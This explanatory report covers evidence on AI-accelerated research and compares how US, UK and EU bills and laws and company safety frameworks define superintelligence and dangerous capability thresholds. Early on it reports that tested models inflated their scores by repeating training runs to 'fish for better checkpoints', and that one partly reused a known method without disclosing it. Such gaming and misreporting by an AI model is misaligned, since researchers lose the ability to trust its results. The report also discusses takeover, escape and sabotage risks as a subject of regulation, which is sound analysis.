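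Cotra warns that if faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors without human help. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. But a year of data is little to base such a forecast on, and researchers might not see a bottleneck until they reach it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe.

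An October test by Epoch AI shows how much AI research still depended on people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving two models 3,000 hours each on AI chips to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

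Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described this in its own working as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method has a 5% chance of a lucky score each time, 20 runs give a 64% chance of at least one. Researchers had to check everything, which reduces the time such an assistant saves.

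Newer models did better, but their training data probably described the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without saying so, and Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up. Carrying out a known idea was therefore still difficult for them. This one task can't represent all of AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such abilities are also becoming harder to test.

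The two findings are compatible because METR measured how fast people and AI make progress together, while Epoch AI measured what AI could invent alone. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments could greatly speed up a laboratory even if it never produced an important idea. Progress would then depend on how quickly people could supply ideas and check results, and that bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion.

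Narayanan expects that bottleneck to last. In a note on Anthropic's figures, he points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, because some work is too vague to specify as a task. He welcomes this because it gives people regular chances to see what the AI is doing and correct it. But he accepts that full recursive self-improvement could end human control, and suggests that regulators focus on it instead of trying to define superintelligence. On this point he is close to those who want to ban superintelligence. An AI that was good only at building better AI would be narrow by any definition, and both sides have reason to keep people involved in its work.

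## Where laws and company policies draw the line

Narayanan would rather regulate recursive self-improvement than define superintelligence. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed bills that would do both and could send developers to prison. The laws that governments have passed don't use the word "superintelligence". They draw the line by how much computing power a model took to train, how much harm it could do, or what people use it for. AI companies' own policies mostly draw it by whether a model has particular skills.

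### Breadth of ability

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The definition became narrower before they introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

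An AI exactly as good as people at most office work would have met the early definition, which is close to a definition of AGI, but not the introduced one. Both are much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, since "most" could mean 51 domains out of 100 and any margin of superiority would be enough.

A court would also have to decide which humans to compare the system with. If the standard were the average adult, a prosecutor could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra already qualifies, since it beats most people at mathematics, programming and many other kinds of desk work. That would be much harder to argue if the standard were the best expert in each field.

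The bill's list of "precursor" traits covers far more systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hacking, deceiving humans and helping to design weapons.

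Reason argues that this would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors' own press release supports that argument, describing current models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Supporters might welcome such a ban, because Sanders and Casar also want to pause advanced AI development. But the pause would end once a new federal department had staff and rules, and the precursor ban might still outlaw the same models after that.

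Read literally, the list could cover some odd cases, such as a poker program, which deceives humans whenever it bluffs. Its maker could reply that bluffing at cards could never lead to superintelligence. The ban on possession is harder to avoid, because anyone who downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would possess a system that can hack. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so people could be guilty without intending to break the law.

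In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The current bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need to separate AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, which is difficult because, as METR estimates, AI assistance already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the full bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

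### Power over people

The Sanders–Casar bill also covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its abilities. This criterion is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, but nobody can test for it directly. An inspector could test for skills that would help an AI take over, but would then have to judge whether those skills were enough.

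A British bill relies entirely on this kind of test. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes an almost identical definition from the bill that Sobel introduced.

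The definition doesn't require breadth or even superhuman ability. A specialised hacking system that could shut down police and army communications might qualify even if it could do nothing else, while a system better than every doctor at medicine would not if it gave nobody a way to defeat the authorities. This is a reasonable way to write a security law, but Bostrom meant something quite different by "superintelligence".

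The draft also lists four "precursor skills":

- carrying out cyberattacks
- manipulating people into harmful actions
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

These closely match four of Bostrom's six strategic skills: hacking, social manipulation, economic productivity and technology research. The draft deals separately with automated AI research, which matches a fifth, intelligence amplification. The sixth, strategizing, has no counterpart, perhaps because it would be hard to ban a model from getting better at planning.

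A precursor skill counts only if the AI can use it "independently", but an AI would still be acting independently if a person only supplied resources or followed its directions. A language model that could guide a beginner through every step of making a pathogen might therefore qualify, while a protein-design model working under a biologist's direction would not. The draft's definition handles human accomplices better than most others do.

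The draft would make it a crime to do work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. If a company trained a model to write better software and unintentionally made it much better at hacking too, the draft would create a presumption that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or acted unreasonably. Many developers of programming models could face this problem, since Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data and still produced a model that was strong at hacking.

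Automating AI research would be illegal, even without bad intentions, if an AI set or strongly influenced the direction of the research and no person had approved the plans before each important stage. A laboratory might comply even if the researcher who signed off each stage barely read the plans. People who broke the main bans could be imprisoned for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

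Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. In a January 2026 exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the British government prefers to regulate most AI at the point of use. That approach suits sector-specific systems well. For example, US market rules already required Knight Capital to control its trading software, which was far too simple to count as superintelligence. Regulating use works less well for a general model that can hack, because criminals who use it don't register with a regulator.

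### Computing power, harm and use

Computing power is much easier to measure than power over people. Developers can estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a standard language model before they start:

C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Several rules use thresholds close to that figure.

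| Rule | Threshold in operations | What it requires above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The developer assesses and reduces "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Similar duties, with faster reporting |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ or more | Development pauses until the new department has rules |
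| US order of 2023, now revoked | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | The developer reports to the government |

The example model would be over the European threshold but under the Californian one. In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

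A threshold based on computing power can apply before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. But it becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained five years later could match one that took 10²⁵ operations while using about 3 × 10²³. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, and so acquire much of its ability with far less training.

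Exceeding the European computing threshold creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous, which its developer can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact. One factor it considers is the number of users, which makes sense because an error in a model used by millions of people can do more damage than the same error in a laboratory. This flexibility helps when the threshold becomes outdated, but it also makes the rule less predictable.

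The revoked US *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set a compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. This exception was sensible but rough. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of genetic sequence, would use about 1.2 × 10²³ operations and would have come under the order, despite being tiny by the standards of language models. A biological model with one billion parameters and the same data would have fallen outside it. So would the drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues used to design toxic molecules, because it designed small molecules and was not trained mainly on biological sequences.

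California's law also defines the "catastrophic risk" it is meant to prevent as one in which a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Fifty deaths is far fewer than a national-scale catastrophe would cause. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, the definition excludes the slow harms described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which no single event kills anyone.

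The EU AI Act comes closer to covering those harms through a separate list of high-risk uses, which applies however powerful the software is. The list includes deciding who gets a loan, a job or public benefits. If a bank, an employer and a benefits office all reject the same person, all three systems could come under the Act, but it regulates each one separately. Stock trading isn't on the list, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, although these are two of the sectors where fast automated decisions have caused the best-documented accidents.

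The United States has also developed a voluntary scheme that measures ability instead of computing power. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes plans for a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency would use to decide whether a model counts as "frontier". Secrecy would make it harder for developers to train a model to the test, or to make it score just low enough to avoid the label. But outsiders couldn't check whether the benchmark measured anything relevant to danger.

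### Company thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for particular abilities in their safety policies. A model that reaches a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI can rate a model "High" or "Critical" in each. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work without people. OpenAI aims to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above California's threshold.

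One sign that a model is Critical for self-improvement is that it makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would fall well short of this, but a court might decide that it met the "greatly accelerate" test in the Sanders–Casar bill. Replacing "greatly" with a number makes a rule clearer, but someone still has to choose the number and measure the speed-up, and METR's estimate was very uncertain.

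The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The manipulation threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show why the threshold is hard to apply. The researchers measured changes in opinion after a conversation, but a small change across an electorate could matter more than a large one in a handful of people.

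Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, but its most unusual threshold, for sabotage, covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets, even if it has only a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive people. This is the company threshold closest to a sector system, because it depends on what people have entrusted to the AI as well as on what the AI can do. But a developer may not know how much its customers have entrusted to its AI.

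These policies fit the evidence on narrower systems better than most laws do, because they can cover a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at other things. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity without having to decide whether it was a superintelligence. But each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own models and can change its policy later. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outside testers such as AISI help, but they can't require a company to act on the results.

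### The White House definition

The White House's Executive Order 14434 renamed AI "super intelligence" but kept its legal definition, which made the legal language more confusing without changing what the law covers. According to the Wiley Rein alert, existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, so a new agency report and an old contract may use different names for the same software.

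The name "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" in a poll that President Trump put to his social media followers, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. It was not chosen for technical accuracy, and Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that it was already a term of art.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition, and no proposal had become public by early December. He may still have met the deadline, since Dickey describes a duty to submit the proposal, not to publish it. If Congress defined "super intelligence" as all AI, the Sanders–Casar ban would not automatically expand, because the bill has its own definition of "artificial superintelligence". But people would have to remember that "super intelligence" meant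 almost any AI, while "artificial superintelligence" meant only the kind the bill would ban.

### Four test cases

The table applies the main definitions to Stockfish, a specialised protein-design model, GPT-6.2 Astra and a team of a thousand Astra agents. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train Astra, so the entries that depend on this are estimates. Several of the legal entries are judgements that a court might disagree with.

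| Definition or rule | Stockfish | Protein-design model | GPT-6.2 Astra | A thousand Astra agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | No, too uneven | Only if the team vastly outperforms existing groups in very many domains |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | No | Not so far | Not by its effects so far; unclear on paid work | Same |
| Sanders–Casar: better than humans in most domains | No | No | Depends on which humans | More likely than for one agent |
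| Sanders–Casar: precursor traits | No | Possibly, if it helps design weapons | Very likely | Very likely |
| UK bill: can defeat the authorities | No | Probably not | Not shown | Possibly |
| UK bill: precursor skills | No | Probably not, if a person directs it | Yes, hacking | Yes, hacking |
| EU systemic-risk presumption | No | No, not general-purpose | Almost certainly | Covers the model, not the team |
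| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No, not general-purpose | Probably | Cover the model, not the team |
| Revoked 2023 US order | No | Yes, if above 10²³ operations | Probably | Covered the model, not the team |
| OpenAI's thresholds | No | Only if OpenAI built it and it reached one | Yes, Critical for cybersecurity | Same rating as the model |
| White House "super intelligence" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

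Stockfish counts as "super intelligence" only under the White House order. This is harmless while the order changes only names, but a ban or licence requirement based on the same definition would be absurd. The harm done when a rule covers a harmless system depends on what the rule requires. Publishing an unnecessary safety report takes a company some staff time, whereas the precursor ban could put its engineers in prison.

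The protein-design model shows the opposite problem, because it could help design a virus but escapes the European and state rules on frontier models. Most of these laws are based on the assumption that danger comes with generality, and this model is specialised. The revoked order was the only one in the table written with such models in mind. Rules on pathogens and checks on DNA orders may still stop someone from using the design. For a specialised model that can't make anything itself, these controls may be better than regulating every biological tool.

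GPT-6.2 Astra is the easiest case for a regulator because it probably exceeds every general computing threshold in the table, it has a plainly dangerous skill, and a large company is responsible for it. An open-weight model with the same skill a year later could be much harder to regulate, especially if better training methods had brought its training compute below 10²⁵ operations.

Rules based on computing power have a gap when applied to a team of agents. They count the operations used to train a model, so they treat a thousand copies the same as one. The bills in Congress and Parliament apply to AI "systems", which a court could interpret to include a team. That interpretation would have mattered in the attack at Hugging Face, which involved more than a thousand agents that shared what they learned. Sanders cited the attack when announcing his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders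 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

A rule could limit the number of agents working together or the computing power they use while running. But a hospital's scheduling agents and a criminal's hacking agents might be equally numerous and use the same amount of computing power. Testing each team of agents would distinguish them, though the results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an inspector would have to test the actual team on the job it would do.
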